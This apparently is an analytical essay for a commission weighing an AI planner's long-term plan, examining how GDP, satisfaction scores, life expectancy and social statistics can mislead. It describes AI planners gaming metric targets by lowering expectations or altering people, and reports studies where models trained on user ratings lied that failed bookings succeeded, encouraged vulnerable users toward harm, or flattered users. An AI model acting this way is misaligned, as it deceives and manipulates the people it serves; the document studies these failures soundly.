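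A commenter on his post proposed a case close to the commission's. Suppose a pill adds thirty healthy years to everyone's life. If it starts out expensive and gradually becomes cheaper, it will add a great deal to GDP. If it is very cheap from the first day, it will add almost nothing, and GDP may even fall because people need less health care. People would live just as long either way, but how much of the commission's forecast gain in life expectancy appears in the GDP line depends largely on how the treatments are priced.

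### Comparing one future with another

Defenders of GDP usually point out that richer countries are better places to live, and Trammell agrees. Someone about to start life in a random country or a random century should hope for one with a high GDP. But the commission is choosing between possible futures for one country. Trammell argues that, of two such futures, we should often hope for the one in which GDP grows more slowly between now and 2046.

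In his main example, an economy produces only food, and the quantity grows by 5% a year. Then someone invents string quartets, whose quantity grows by 1% a year. As people get plenty to eat, they spend more of their money on music, and measured growth sinks towards 1%, even though they have as much food as they would have had without the music, and the music too. If the music later disappears, real GDP falls further, and the country ends up with the same food as one that never had music but a lower real GDP.

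This can't happen if everyone has the same tastes and divides their spending in the same way however rich they are. In reality, the poor spend a much larger share of their money on food. Trammell also suggests that inventing more goods might often slow GDP growth, because researchers have to spread their efforts more thinly and new goods start out expensive and scarce. He offers models and doesn't estimate how often the better future would have the lower GDP. The examples still weaken the usual defence, because the correlation between countries would hold even if it failed completely between possible futures.

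An AI planner with a GDP target could exploit this. Trammell notes that banning the string quartets would make GDP grow faster. A planner could get a similar effect without an open ban by putting little research into new goods whose output grows slowly.

GDP is a better guide over short periods than long ones. It weights each good by what people will pay for a little more of it, so growth over a year or two is a reasonable sign that people are getting more of what they want. Reviewers who approve a plan in stages can use it this way. Over thirty years, though, the accumulated total could be misleading even if each yearly figure were sensible.

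### AI in the national accounts

In March 2025 the UN Statistical Commission adopted a new version of the System of National Accounts, the international manual for calculating GDP. Countries expect to apply it from about 2029. The new manual treats data as an asset that firms produce and lists AI as a separate kind of software. When a company trains a model for its own use, the spending counts as investment and adds to GDP straight away, whereas a chatbot subscription it pays for counts as an input and adds to GDP only through what the company goes on to sell.

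The new manual also gives more prominence to net domestic product, which is GDP minus the value that buildings, machines and natural resources lose during the year. Chips become obsolete within a few years. An economy that put much of its output into replacing them could have a very high GDP and a much lower net product, and the scorecard shows only GDP.

Diane Coyle and John Lourenze Poquiz, in *Making AI Count* (2025), argue that existing economic statistics are poorly equipped to capture AI's effects. For example, if a family stops paying an accountant $300 and prepares the same tax return with a free AI assistant, GDP falls by $300 although the family is better off. Statisticians could in principle treat this as a fall in the price of tax advice, but they would have to decide that the assistant and the accountant provide the same service. They would have to make the same judgment for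 every other service that people move from paid professionals to AI.

A group led by Erik Brynjolfsson surveys people about how much money they would accept to give up a product, including free ones, and adds the result to GDP. Trammell thinks a perfect survey of this kind would solve the problem of new goods if people's tastes met the conditions described above. But the survey can only be done after the new goods exist, because people in year 0 can't say how much they would want to give up something they have never used.

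### Counting long lives and leisure

Even a perfect count of output would leave out how long people live and how hard they work. In *Beyond GDP?* (2016), the economists Charles Jones and Peter Klenow combined average consumption, leisure, inequality and life expectancy in one measure. They asked what share of American consumption would make a person in the United States as well off, on average, as a person in another country. If λ is that share, then in simplified form:

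log λ = log(c / c_US) + [v(ℓ) − v(ℓ_US)] − ½(σ² − σ²_US) + [(e − e_US) / e_US] × u

Here c is average consumption, v(ℓ) is the value of leisure, σ² measures inequality in consumption, e is life expectancy and u is the value of a year of life in that country. Inequality lowers the score because people in the model dislike risk, and a person who could be born into any household might be born into a poor one.

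The table gives some results for 2007, according to Microeconomic Insights' *Growth and well-being*, a summary of the research.

| Country | Income per person (US = 100) | Welfare (US = 100) | Main reasons for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 67 | 92 | Longer lives, more leisure, less inequality |
| South Korea | 58 | 45 | Low consumption, long working hours |
| Singapore | 117 | 57 | High investment, long working hours |
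| Botswana | about 20 | below 5 | AIDS, extreme inequality |

Jones and Klenow found a correlation of 0.98 between welfare and income across the 13 countries in their main sample, so income per person ranks countries well. But welfare typically differed from income by about a third, and the gap can be much larger for a single country. Singapore is the most relevant case for an AI economy, because less than half of its output went to consumption. In an economy where machines mostly built more machines, that share would be even smaller.

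This measure would be a poor replacement for the GDP line because it doesn't work well for economies very different from those it was designed for. At the value that Jones and Klenow place on a year of American life, raising life expectancy from 80 to 300 would be worth as much as multiplying consumption by roughly a million, which would outweigh everything else in the commission's plan. The formula is reasonable for comparing lifespans that differ by a decade or two, but there is no evidence about how people value a third century of life. Trammell adds that the measure has the same problem with new goods as GDP, because it starts from real consumption.

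### If output booms and wages fall

*The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, an essay published in February 2026 by the investment research firm Citrini Research, raises a different worry. It is written as a memo from June 2028 and presents a scenario, not a prediction. AI agents replace white-collar workers, and companies spend the savings on more AI. Output per hour grows faster than at any time since the 1950s, and GDP keeps rising strongly for a while, but real wages fall. A product manager who earned $180,000 a year ends up driving for Uber for $45,000. Because machines don't buy consumer goods, consumer businesses weaken and cut more staff. By the date of the memo, unemployment is 10.2% and the American stock market has fallen 38% from its peak. Commentators in the story use the term "Ghost GDP" for output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates through the real economy.

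The essay alarmed Wall Street. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* that the trading firm Citadel Securities blamed the essay on ignorance of basic macroeconomics. The accounting supports the critics on one point, that a lasting boom in GDP is hard to combine with a collapse in total demand. All output counted in GDP becomes somebody's income, so if wages fall while output rises, profits must rise. If the owners spend those profits on themselves or invest them, GDP stays up. If they do neither, sales fall and GDP falls with them. Other critics expected cheaper labour to bring prices down, so that people on lower wages might still be able to afford more.

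The second objection is weaker because of Baumol's effect. AI may make translation and tax advice almost free without making land any cheaper, and people with low incomes spend much of their money on rent. Neither objection rules out a milder version of the scenario, in which output grows for decades without a crash while most households become poorer. This could happen as long as the owners of the machines kept buying things or building more machines, and GDP would not show the problem.

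Something like this has happened on a smaller scale. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker in Britain rose by about 46% and real wages by only about 12%, according to the economic historian Robert Allen, who calls the period "Engels' pause". Wages later caught up, when factories needed more workers than they could easily find. The gap between productivity and wages has been smaller in high-income countries recently, where productivity rose 29% between 1999 and 2024 and real wages rose 15%, according to International Labour Organization figures cited in *GAGI* (Kandasamy, 2026).

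### Adjusting GDP for inequality

Kandasamy, an independent researcher, proposes a Gini-adjusted index to reveal such gaps. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same income, to 1, where one person has all of it. The index for a given year is:

(1 − Gini) × real GDP per person ÷ consumer price index

Kandasamy then divides the result by its value in 2010. Anyone can calculate the index from public data, which is its main attraction. In all seven large economies he studies, it grew more slowly than GDP per person, and the gap widened after 2022. He notes that the widening coincided with the spread of generative AI but doesn't show that AI caused it.

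The gap probably has more to do with inflation than with inequality. Real GDP is already adjusted for inflation, and dividing it by consumer prices adjusts it again. Kandasamy defends this by arguing that households buy different things from those the country produces. That would justify correcting for the difference between the two price indices, but he divides by the entire consumer price index. By his figures, the American Gini coefficient rose from 0.400 to 0.418, which lowers his index by 3%. American consumer prices rose 24.6% between January 2019 and March 2026, which lowers it by about 20%. The widening of the gap after 2022 also coincided with a surge in inflation. He acknowledges that he hasn't tested a version that adjusts for inflation only once.

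Amartya Sen proposed a simpler measure in 1976, which multiplies average real income by one minus the Gini coefficient. If the plan raised GDP per person twentyfold and the Gini coefficient from 0.35 to 0.90, Sen's measure would rise about threefold. But it is still an average, so it could rise while the poorest households lost everything. It also assumes that GDP reaches households, which would be false if companies kept their profits and spent them on machines. Forecasts of what the median household and the poorest tenth would consume would be more useful to the commission than either index.

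### Would GDP still go with health and schooling?

People in countries with high GDP per person generally live longer, lose fewer children and spend more years at school. This is the best argument for keeping GDP on the scorecard, since a reviewer who knew only a country's income could guess a good deal about how its people live. In 1975 the demographer Samuel Preston showed that life expectancy rises steeply with income among poor countries and more slowly among rich ones. But he found that rising incomes explained only a small part of the worldwide gain in life expectancy between the 1930s and the 1960s. People were living longer than before at the same level of income, probably because of advances such as vaccines and antibiotics.

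The connection between income and health also depends on who receives the income. Wages pay for food and housing, and taxes on wages and spending pay for clinics and schools. Employers and governments have reasons to keep workers healthy and educated, and workers can strike if neglected. If AI does most of the work, all of these links between income and health could weaken, even if GDP is twenty times higher. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) similarly argues that wages may stop being a reliable way to share out what an economy produces, and that prices may move further from social value. It keeps GDP only as a partial signal. Some AI researchers also fear gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over institutions that no longer need their work.

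Countries that live on oil are a rough guide to an economy rebuilt by AI, because a few workers can produce most of their output. By 2008 oil had raised average income in Equatorial Guinea to the level of some European countries, but people there lived about twenty years less than Europeans. Norway also became rich from oil, and Norwegians live long and healthy lives. Jones and Klenow's measure puts Norway's welfare below its income, mainly because the country saves so much of its oil revenue.

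Oil is an imperfect comparison, since most Norwegians have jobs that have nothing to do with it. But Norway was a democracy with strong unions before it found oil, and Equatorial Guinea was a dictatorship. This suggests that people in a high-output economy can be healthy even when the output doesn't reach them as wages, if they have some other way to claim a share. The commission can't tell from the GDP forecast whether they would, so it would have to find out from the rest of the plan who would own the machines, who could tax them, and whether ordinary people could still remove a government that kept the proceeds.

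## Would people's reported satisfaction show that an AI-planned future is good?

The commission can't picture the country in year 30, but the people who live there will know it from experience. If they say they are satisfied, the commission could rely on their judgment instead of its own. The planner forecasts that their average life satisfaction will rise from 6.8 to 9.2 out of 10. Finland, which usually comes first in international rankings, averages less than 8.

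### The questions and the case for asking them

Survey organisations mostly use three kinds of question:

- Life satisfaction. Britain's Office for National Statistics asks, "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?", and people answer from 0 ("not at all") to 10 ("completely").
- The Cantril ladder, named after the psychologist Hadley Cantril. Gallup asks people to imagine a ladder whose top step, 10, is the best possible life for them and whose bottom step, 0, is the worst. They say which step they are standing on.
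- Feelings. Interviewers ask how happy or anxious people felt yesterday. In a more thorough version, the Day Reconstruction Method, people go back over their day hour by hour and record what they were doing, who they were with and how they felt. This costs too much for most large surveys.

The main argument for the life satisfaction question is that people decide for themselves what to count. GDP includes only what the national accounts cover, but a person rating her life can consider a divorce, a dull job or a valley she loves. What Works Wellbeing, in *Wellbeing in policy*, recommends the question for this reason and because it is easy to explain. Frijters and colleagues go further and want governments to make wellbeing their goal. *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?* (Prati and Senik, 2026) reports that 85% of OECD countries with a national wellbeing framework use life satisfaction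 in it.

People's reported satisfaction also predicts what they do. In 2022 Caspar Kaiser and Andrew Oswald published a study of about 700,000 people in three countries. People who gave low scores were more likely to later leave their jobs, partners and neighbourhoods, and a single score predicted this better than a set of economic and social facts about them.

Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023) point out in *From Happiness Data to Economic Conclusions* that economists disagree about what people are rating. Some assume that the answer reflects the present moment, and others that it reflects a whole life, including the years to come. Someone enjoying the last good year before a collapse could honestly rate the present at 9 and her future at 3. Some surveys also have low response rates, such as 17% for the British questions in early 2023. If the unhappiest people stopped taking part, the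 average would rise.

### Has economic growth made people more satisfied?

In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin reported that richer people were happier than poorer people in the same country, but that Americans as a whole had not become happier as the country grew richer. If he was right, the commission should not expect a twentyfold rise in income to produce much of the forecast rise in satisfaction.

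Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers challenged this in 2008, arguing that countries do become more satisfied as their economies grow. The data are hard to interpret. In the American ladder series that Prati and Senik assembled, the average rose from 6.58 in 1959 to 7.28 in 2008, while real GDP per person almost tripled. But the rises came when the series switched between surveys, and there is no clear trend within any survey. Reported satisfaction has also stayed flat in most developed countries and in India, though not in China or in Central and Eastern Europe.

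Economists who accept the flat trend have two main explanations for it. According to the "hedonic treadmill", satisfaction depends on the gap between what people have and what they expect, so it stays the same when both rise together. The other explanation is scale shift, a change in what people mean by a given score. People might be more satisfied than their grandparents but grade their lives more strictly because they can imagine a better "best possible life". Since both explanations predict a flat trend, the trend alone can't show which is right.

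Prati and Senik looked for scale shift in people's memories. In 1964, Americans placed their lives five years earlier at 5.92 on average, although people interviewed in 1959 had given an average of 6.58. Prati and Senik attribute most of such gaps to the scale. They subtract 0.12 for faulty memory, an amount they estimated by asking people to recall a rating from two weeks before. Their model is:

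reported score = (satisfaction − *k*) / *d*

Satisfaction is measured in steps of the original scale, *k* is how far the bottom of the scale has risen, and *d* is how much the scale has stretched. If the scale stretches by a tenth and its bottom stays fixed, a person whose satisfaction is 8 will report 7.3. If instead both ends rise by two steps, she will report 6.

If the American scale only stretched, satisfaction in 2008 was about two and a half times its 1959 level, or 17.2 on the 1959 scale. If both ends of the scale rose equally, satisfaction roughly doubled. These figures are uncertain because Prati and Senik multiply or add corrections over ten periods, so a small constant error grows. They found that satisfaction still rose when they assumed a memory error five times as large. But they don't claim to have ruled out the treadmill, and they say no study has yet separated it from scale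 shift.

Harrison (2025), in *Scaling the Easterlin Paradox*, used a method that doesn't depend on memory. If the scale has stretched, the same event should now move people fewer steps along it. Harrison measured, in about 650,000 German survey observations from 1991 to 2022, how far scores moved after five events, including losing a job and losing a spouse. The average effect fell by about 35%. If these events still feel as good or bad as they did, each step is now about one and a half times as wide (1 ÷ 0.65), and Germans may be up to 50% more satisfied than their scores indicate. But losing a job, for example, might hurt less now for reasons other than age and local unemployment, which he took into account.

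Both studies suggest that scores understate improvements in people's lives. Scores can also hide the effects of a disaster. Ukrainians reported the same average satisfaction in 2023 as in 2018, despite the Russian invasion. After correcting for scale shift, Prati and Senik estimate that satisfaction fell by about two steps. The war had apparently lowered people's idea of the best life they could have.

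### Relabelling the scale

Even if everyone used the scale in the same way and nobody's use of it changed, averaging the answers would be a problem, because they show the order of people's satisfaction levels but not how far apart they are. Someone who answers 9 is more satisfied than someone who answers 8, but that difference might be larger than the difference between 4 and 5.

For example, suppose everyone answers 7 under plan A, while half the people answer 4 and half answer 9 under plan B. Plan A has the higher average, 7 against 6.5. But if the steps near the top of the scale represent larger differences in satisfaction, so that a 9 should count as 12, plan B has the higher average, 8 against 7, even though nobody has changed an answer.

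Bond and Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales*, showed that in large samples some relabelling of this kind will almost always reverse a comparison between two groups' averages. They re-examined nine well-known results, including Easterlin's paradox and the effects of marriage and children, and found that none could be established without assuming something about how satisfaction is spread among people.

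Critics replied that a relabelling may be possible but far-fetched. Kaiser and Vendrik (2020), in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, showed that whether a reversal can happen depends on whether satisfied and dissatisfied people respond differently to whatever is under study. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, found in experiments that most people treat the steps of a scale as equal or nearly equal. They also reproduced more than 28,000 estimates from 73 papers on wellbeing. About 60% of the results could be reversed if any relabelling was allowed, but only about 25% if it had to be plausible. The relative sizes of effects were much less secure. Estimates of how much income would make up for losing a job varied a great deal under mild relabelling, which makes it hard to put a money value on wellbeing.

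The commission could avoid some of this by asking for the whole distribution of scores in year 30. An average of 9.2 is compatible with 800,000 people at 0 and the other 9.2 million at 10. Whether that would be better than today depends on how bad a 0 is, which the scale doesn't show. If, for every step above 0, the forecast has a larger share of people at or above that step than today, no relabelling that keeps the steps in order can reverse the comparison. But this works only if people in year 30 mean the same thing by each step as people today, so it can't deal with scale shift.

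### How the score could reach 9.2

The table applies Prati and Senik's formula to invented numbers. For simplicity, the bottom of the scale stays fixed, so *k* is 0. Satisfaction and the best imaginable life are both measured in steps of today's scale.

| Year 30 | Satisfaction | Best life people can imagine | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today, for comparison | 6.8 | 10 | 6.8 |
| Better lives | 9.2 | 10 | 9.2 |
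| Same lives, lower expectations | 6.8 | 7.4 | 9.2 |
| Worse lives, much lower expectations | 5.5 | 6.0 | 9.2 |
| Same lives, altered people | 9.2 | 10 | 9.2 |
| Much better lives, higher expectations | 13.6 | 20 | 6.8 |

Expectations might fall because schools stopped teaching children how people live elsewhere, or because nobody remembered anything better. A plan that made life much better might also leave the score unchanged, as in the last row, and a commission that relied on the score would reject it.

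In the row for altered people, homes, work and families are no better than today's, but a drug or genetic treatment makes people more content. The figures are the same as for better lives, and even a perfect correction for scale shift would not separate the two, because the altered people really are more satisfied. Robert Nozick's thought experiment about a machine that gives people any experience they like is similar. If the treadmill theory is right, lowering people's expectations would have the same effect as the drug, raising satisfaction itself and not just the score.

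Asking people in year 30 to compare their lives with the past would not settle the question either. Prati and Senik found that, looking back, happy people tend to overestimate how much their lives have improved, while unhappy people exaggerate how much theirs have got worse. People made content by a drug would therefore probably tell an interviewer that the country had improved.

### When people want less

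Philosophers have discussed a similar problem since the 1980s, that of adaptive preferences, which are wants that have adjusted to what is available. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) is named after the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox changes his mind without choosing to or noticing, which Elster distinguished from deliberately training oneself to want less, as a monk might.

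In a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, 48.5% of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but only 2.5% of widows did. Widows were among the most deprived people in India, so Amartya Sen concluded that they had learned not to expect good health or to complain about lacking it. Martha Nussbaum's *Women and Human Development* (2000) describes Jayamma, who had carried bricks at a kiln in Kerala for decades. Men there earned more and could move on to skilled work, but Jayamma did not think anyone had wronged her. Sen and Nussbaum both want governments to consider what people are able to do and be, such as whether they can read, stay healthy and take part in politics, as well as how they feel.

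The idea that people adapt to bad conditions gives reviewers a reason to override what people say about their own lives, which can be insulting and is often mistaken. Uma Narayan wrote about women in a religious community in Delhi who wore the veil. They disliked parts of the custom, valued others, and knew what they would lose by giving it up. An outsider who puts their choice down to conditioning ignores their reasons. Elizabeth Barnes made a similar argument about disability. When disabled people report good lives, others often assume that they have merely adapted, but they would give the same reports if their lives were good.

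People also adapt less completely than is often thought. According to Prati and Senik, the paralysed accident victims in a 1978 study by Philip Brickman and colleagues rated themselves significantly less happy than the comparison group, although the study is widely cited as proof that people recover their former happiness after being paralysed. Reports of satisfaction therefore contain information even among people whose circumstances have changed drastically.

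A reviewer who dismisses every report that surprises her will learn nothing from a survey. Asking how people came to be satisfied is more defensible than declaring that they shouldn't be. She can find out whether they knew about other ways of living, whether they could have chosen one, and whether complaining would have harmed them. These questions matter more for an AI plan than they did in Bengal, because a planner with a satisfaction target would have a reason to lower people's expectations, whereas nobody lowered the widows' expectations to improve a statistic.

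### Aiming at a single question

Even if nobody's expectations change and everyone answers sincerely, a satisfaction score may give the wrong weight to the things people care about. In 2012 Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz, Miles Kimball and Alex Rees-Jones asked people to choose between imaginary options, such as a job paying $80,000 with time for seven and a half hours' sleep and one paying $140,000 with time for six. They also asked which option would make people more satisfied. The two answers matched in roughly 80% of cases. Where they differed, people tended to choose more income than they thought would be best for their satisfaction.

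Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2020), in *Self-reported wellbeing indicators are a valuable complement to traditional economic indicators*, therefore want governments to collect satisfaction scores but don't think the scores can yet compete with economic statistics. They cut one argument from the final version, which Kimball later published in *National Well-Being Indexes and Goodhart's Law*. It runs as follows:

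1. People care about many things, and a satisfaction question gives some of them less weight than people themselves would. The next generation, people in other countries and income may be among these.
2. While nobody aims at the score, it may still rise and fall with wellbeing as a whole.
3. A government that aims at the score has a limited budget. It will move money towards whatever raises the score most and away from everything the question underweights.
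4. The score then rises while things that people care about get worse, so it is no longer a good sign of wellbeing.

This can happen even if the government has no bad intentions. Suppose free concerts would raise this year's average satisfaction by 0.2, and flood defences for the next generation would raise it by 0.02 at the same cost. Most people might vote for the flood defences, but a planner with a satisfaction target would choose the concerts. It would make the same kind of choice for every item in a thirty-year plan.

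A defender of satisfaction scores could answer that people are wrong to want so much income, and that judging plans by satisfaction would correct for this mistake. Easterlin's paradox gives this answer some support. But the answer doesn't extend to flood defences or foreign aid, because people can want these for the sake of others without expecting to benefit themselves.

### Judging a future before or after it happens

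The commission also has to decide whose opinion of the future should count. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), a report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu on how to get AI systems to tell people what they know, considers two ways people could rate an AI system's action. They could say how things turned out after the action, which is a hindsight rating, or judge the action beforehand from a prediction of its results, which is a foresight rating.

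One of their examples is an advertisement that would make people obsessed with paperclips. People who saw a prediction of this would refuse to run the advertisement, but people who had watched it would be delighted with their paperclips and glad to have seen it. An AI system that aims for high ratings in hindsight will therefore run the advertisement, even if every rating is sincere.

Foresight ratings avoid this problem as long as people can understand the prediction. If the predicted future is strange enough, they can't tell whether its inhabitants are happy because things have gone well or because something has changed what they want. If they then trust the inhabitants' own opinion, they are using a hindsight rating again. The commission would do this if it relied on the satisfaction forecast. It would vote in year 0, but on a prediction of what people will say in year 30, so a plan that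 changed those people to make them report more satisfaction would get a better score.

Christiano and his co-authors suggest passing the judgment forward in short steps. People trust the person they will be tomorrow, provided nothing sinister happens overnight, and tomorrow they can decide whether to trust the person they will be the day after. Each version of the person judges someone almost like themselves. This works only if nobody manipulates them at any step, and a planner with thirty years could still change them greatly through many small steps.

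Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, set out the problem mathematically. Most methods for aligning AI systems assume that a person's preferences never change. Carroll and colleagues let the person's state of mind, θ, change over time, partly because of what the AI system does. The total score then depends on which state of mind does the scoring:

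- Each moment judged by the person as they are at that moment: R(θ₀) + R(θ₁) + R(θ₂) + …
- Every moment judged by the person as they were at the start: R(θ₀) + R(θ₀) + R(θ₀) + …

In one example, Bob has an AI system that can show him conspiracy theories. At first he hates them and rates them −100. But seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates the same material +100. If the system adds up his ratings at each moment over three or more rounds, the later gains outweigh the early loss, and the policy with the highest total is always to show him conspiracy theories.

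If the system instead keeps using Bob's original ratings, it leaves him alone, as he would have wanted. But if he already believed conspiracy theories, it will keep feeding them to him and prevent him from growing out of them. A plan that people in 1800 approved under this rule might have protected customs that almost everyone now rejects. The formula also doesn't show whether to trust Bob's original ratings or his later ones, since with the same numbers and a different story, the AI system's influence could look like a good education.

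Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of choosing whose preferences count. Some led to influence that people would object to, and others were so restrictive that the AI system could do nothing in many situations. The researchers remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose wishes change without having solved the problem in theory. But friends usually understand the change they are encouraging, and the commission would not understand the change it was encouraging.

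### Chatbots trained to please

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model to win approval from simulated users, who rated it with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Some users asked the model to book a trip, but the booking tool always failed. They disliked hearing about the error and couldn't see what had happened, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. In another setting, users who wanted to take drugs or steal gave better ratings when the model encouraged them, so it learned to encourage them.

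When only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable in this way, the model learned to recognise them from what they said about themselves. It gave them harmful encouragement and gave the others sensible advice. An average rating would have hidden the harm, and standard tests for flattery and toxic language often missed it. Williams and colleagues designed the vulnerable users to reward harmful answers, so the experiment shows what training can do when such people exist but does not measure how common they are.

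OpenAI had a milder version of this problem with real users. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and withdrew the update within days because the model had begun to flatter people and agree with bad ideas. OpenAI later explained that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training, which had probably weakened other signals that kept flattery in check. Automated tests and a trial with a small number of users had both given good results. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, which it later called a mistake. Users' ratings had failed to reveal a problem that the testers noticed, even though a chatbot's replies are far easier to judge than a country's future.

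In a 2026 paper in *Science*, Myra Cheng and colleagues found that, across 11 leading models, AI endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. In experiments, talking to a flattering model about a real quarrel made participants surer that they were right and less willing to make up with the other person, but they trusted the flattering model more and preferred it.

In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues studied about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, looking for ones that might distort users' beliefs or lead them to act against their own values. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand, but users rated the conversations with this potential more favourably than others. Ratings fell below average when users appeared to have acted on the chatbot's advice against their own values, which suggests that some came to regret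 it. Ratings stayed high when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them. A life satisfaction survey covers much more than a rating of one conversation, but people who don't know that their beliefs are false have no reason to give a lower score in either.

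## Which health and social statistics keep their meaning when bodies and societies change?

Satisfaction scores depend on what people say about their lives. The commission's scorecard also includes figures that officials produce by counting deaths, pupils and jobs, such as a life expectancy of 300 years and a dashboard of health and social indicators that are all green. Nobody can raise these figures simply by lowering people's expectations, but they are informative only if people live more or less as they do now.

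### Life expectancy without ageing

The planner can forecast a life expectancy of 300 years by year 30, even though the oldest person in the country could then be about 150 at most. This is possible because statisticians calculate life expectancy from the death rates at every age in a single year. They work out how long a newborn would live, on average, if she faced those same rates all her life. This measure is called period life expectancy, and the UN and the World Bank use it, according to Our World in Data. Statistics Netherlands' *Life expectancy* describes it as the average age that newborns would reach if progress in health care stopped that year.

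Cohort life expectancy follows people born in the same year and uses the death rates they experience as they age, so nobody can calculate it exactly until everyone in the group has died. The ONS, Britain's statistics office, finds that period life expectancy is 8 to 10 years too low for people born in England and Wales between 1950 and 2000, because death rates have kept falling and should continue to fall.

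Now suppose the plan ends ageing, and everyone has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying each year, mostly in accidents. The chance of surviving *t* years is 0.999 multiplied by itself *t* times, and life expectancy is the sum of these chances:

1 + 0.999 + 0.999² + 0.999³ + … = 1 ÷ 0.001 = 1,000 years

If people of every age had a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying each year, half would die before about 693, and 37% would live past 1,000. A woman of 500 could expect another 1,000 years, just like a newborn. This risk is realistic, as University of Illinois Physics Van's *Mortality Stats* (2011) calculates that American accident rates alone would give a typical lifetime of about 1,600 years.

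All of this assumes accident rates stay fixed for 1,000 years. Statisticians would publish the same figure in each row of the table because they would see the same death rates in year 30.

| Yearly risk of death after year 30 | Published life expectancy | Average length of life |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 years | 1,000 years |
| Rises by 1% a year | 1,000 years | About 200 years |
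| Falls by 1% a year, forever | 1,000 years | No finite average, because about 90% would never die |

Aubrey de Grey, who campaigns for research to end ageing, calls the period measure "a purely artificial construction" in *Escape Velocity*. He is interested in a scenario like the one in the last row, where death rates fall so fast that people's remaining life expectancy rises as they get older.

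Rare disasters would matter more than this smooth change in risk. A 1 in 500 chance each year of a war that killed half the population would cut life expectancy from 1,000 years to 500, but death rates from a peaceful year would not show that risk. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) argues that if wars and revolutions kept their historical frequency but happened on the timescale of a society running at computer speed, a person would have to survive an implausible number of them to reach an ordinary old age.

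When people live very long, tiny differences in risk can greatly change lifespan statistics. *Somatic mutations impose an entropic upper bound on human lifespan* gives a median lifespan of 1,992 years if people kept the death rate of Swiss 20-year-olds, and 10,395 years if they kept that of 8-year-olds. These are thought experiments, and the paper argues that mutations in the body's cells limit how long real people can live.

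Biologists have argued about how much data they need to say that an animal doesn't age. According to *Naked mole-rat mortality rates defy Gompertzian laws by not increasing with age*, these rodents' risk of dying stays flat, though ageing might begin later than the data can show. Other biologists objected that about 12 years of observations covered only a small part of the animals' lives. The commission's planner would be in a weaker position in year 30, because to calculate a life expectancy of 300 it would have to assume death rates for every age between 150 and 300, which nobody would have reached.

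If life expectancy rose from 80 to 300 as forecast, the gain would not reflect the same improvements as past gains. *Compression of Morbidity 1980–2011* reports that American life expectancy rose from 49.2 years in 1900 to 77.9 in 2007, with only slow gains after age 65. Falling infant mortality was the most important reason for such gains around the world. In countries with a life expectancy below 30, about a fifth of babies die before their first birthday, while in countries above 80 the rate is more than 100 times lower, according to Economics from the Top Down's *The Human Lifespan Probably has an Upper Limit … and Why That’s Good* (2026). Rising life expectancy therefore used to go with clean water, vaccines and healthier mothers. A rise to 300 would have to come almost entirely from treating adults, and a country could achieve it while neglecting its children's education or its poorest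 families.

### Health when people can choose their bodies

Disease and disability rates count people whose bodies fall short of some norm. In 1977, the philosopher Christopher Boorse proposed judging each person's health by comparison with others of the same age and sex. By that standard, an 85-year-old with brittle bones may be healthy, while a 25-year-old with the same bones would be ill. If most people kept the bones of a 25-year-old into old age, the same 85-year-old would count as ill even though her body had not changed.

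Doctors already change the thresholds that define disease. In 2017, American heart specialists lowered the threshold for high blood pressure from 140/90 to 130/80 for good medical reasons. This raised the share of American adults classified as having the condition from about 32% to 46%, although no one's blood pressure had changed.

The problem would be worse if people could choose very different bodies. Someone who gave up her legs to live in orbit would count as disabled under today's norm but well equipped under her neighbours'. Officials could count only people who say their bodies prevent them from doing what they want, but that would miss people who had learned to want less, like the widows in Sen's example. The quality weights in QALYs, which the next section discusses, depend on the same norm.

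### School, work and money

Years of schooling are a useful statistic if people learn mostly at school and learn something there each year. If AI tutors could teach a child to read in a month, or adults could get skills from an implant, a country with less schooling might have better-educated people. Young people might also spend 20 years in school and learn little because machines did all their work for them.

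An older measure of education lost its usefulness in a similar way. Since 1754, English law has required couples to sign the marriage register, or make a mark if they couldn't write. Historians use the signatures to estimate who could read. In 1840 about two-thirds of grooms and half of brides signed their names. By 1900 about 97% of both did, and a signature was no longer much evidence of whether a person could follow a newspaper.

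The unemployment rate keeps its usual meaning only while most adults want a job. Officials calculate it by dividing the number of people who have no work and are looking for it by the number who either have work or are looking. Suppose a country has 7 million adults, of whom 95,000 have jobs, 5,000 are looking for one and the rest don't need to work. The unemployment rate is 5%, an ordinary figure today, although more than 98% of adults have no job. The rate would be the same if the rest had given up looking and lived in misery.

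The US census used to ask people for their usual occupation and count them as "gainful workers". During the Depression, this count included millions who had an occupation but no job, so from 1940 the census asked instead what people had been doing in a particular week.

The American poverty line is based on a pattern of family spending that no longer holds. In the early 1960s the government economist Mollie Orshansky took the cost of a minimal diet and multiplied it by three, because a 1955 survey had found that families spent about a third of their income on food. Americans now spend roughly an eighth. The government has mostly adjusted her line only for inflation, and repeating her method with today's food share would give a line more than twice as high.

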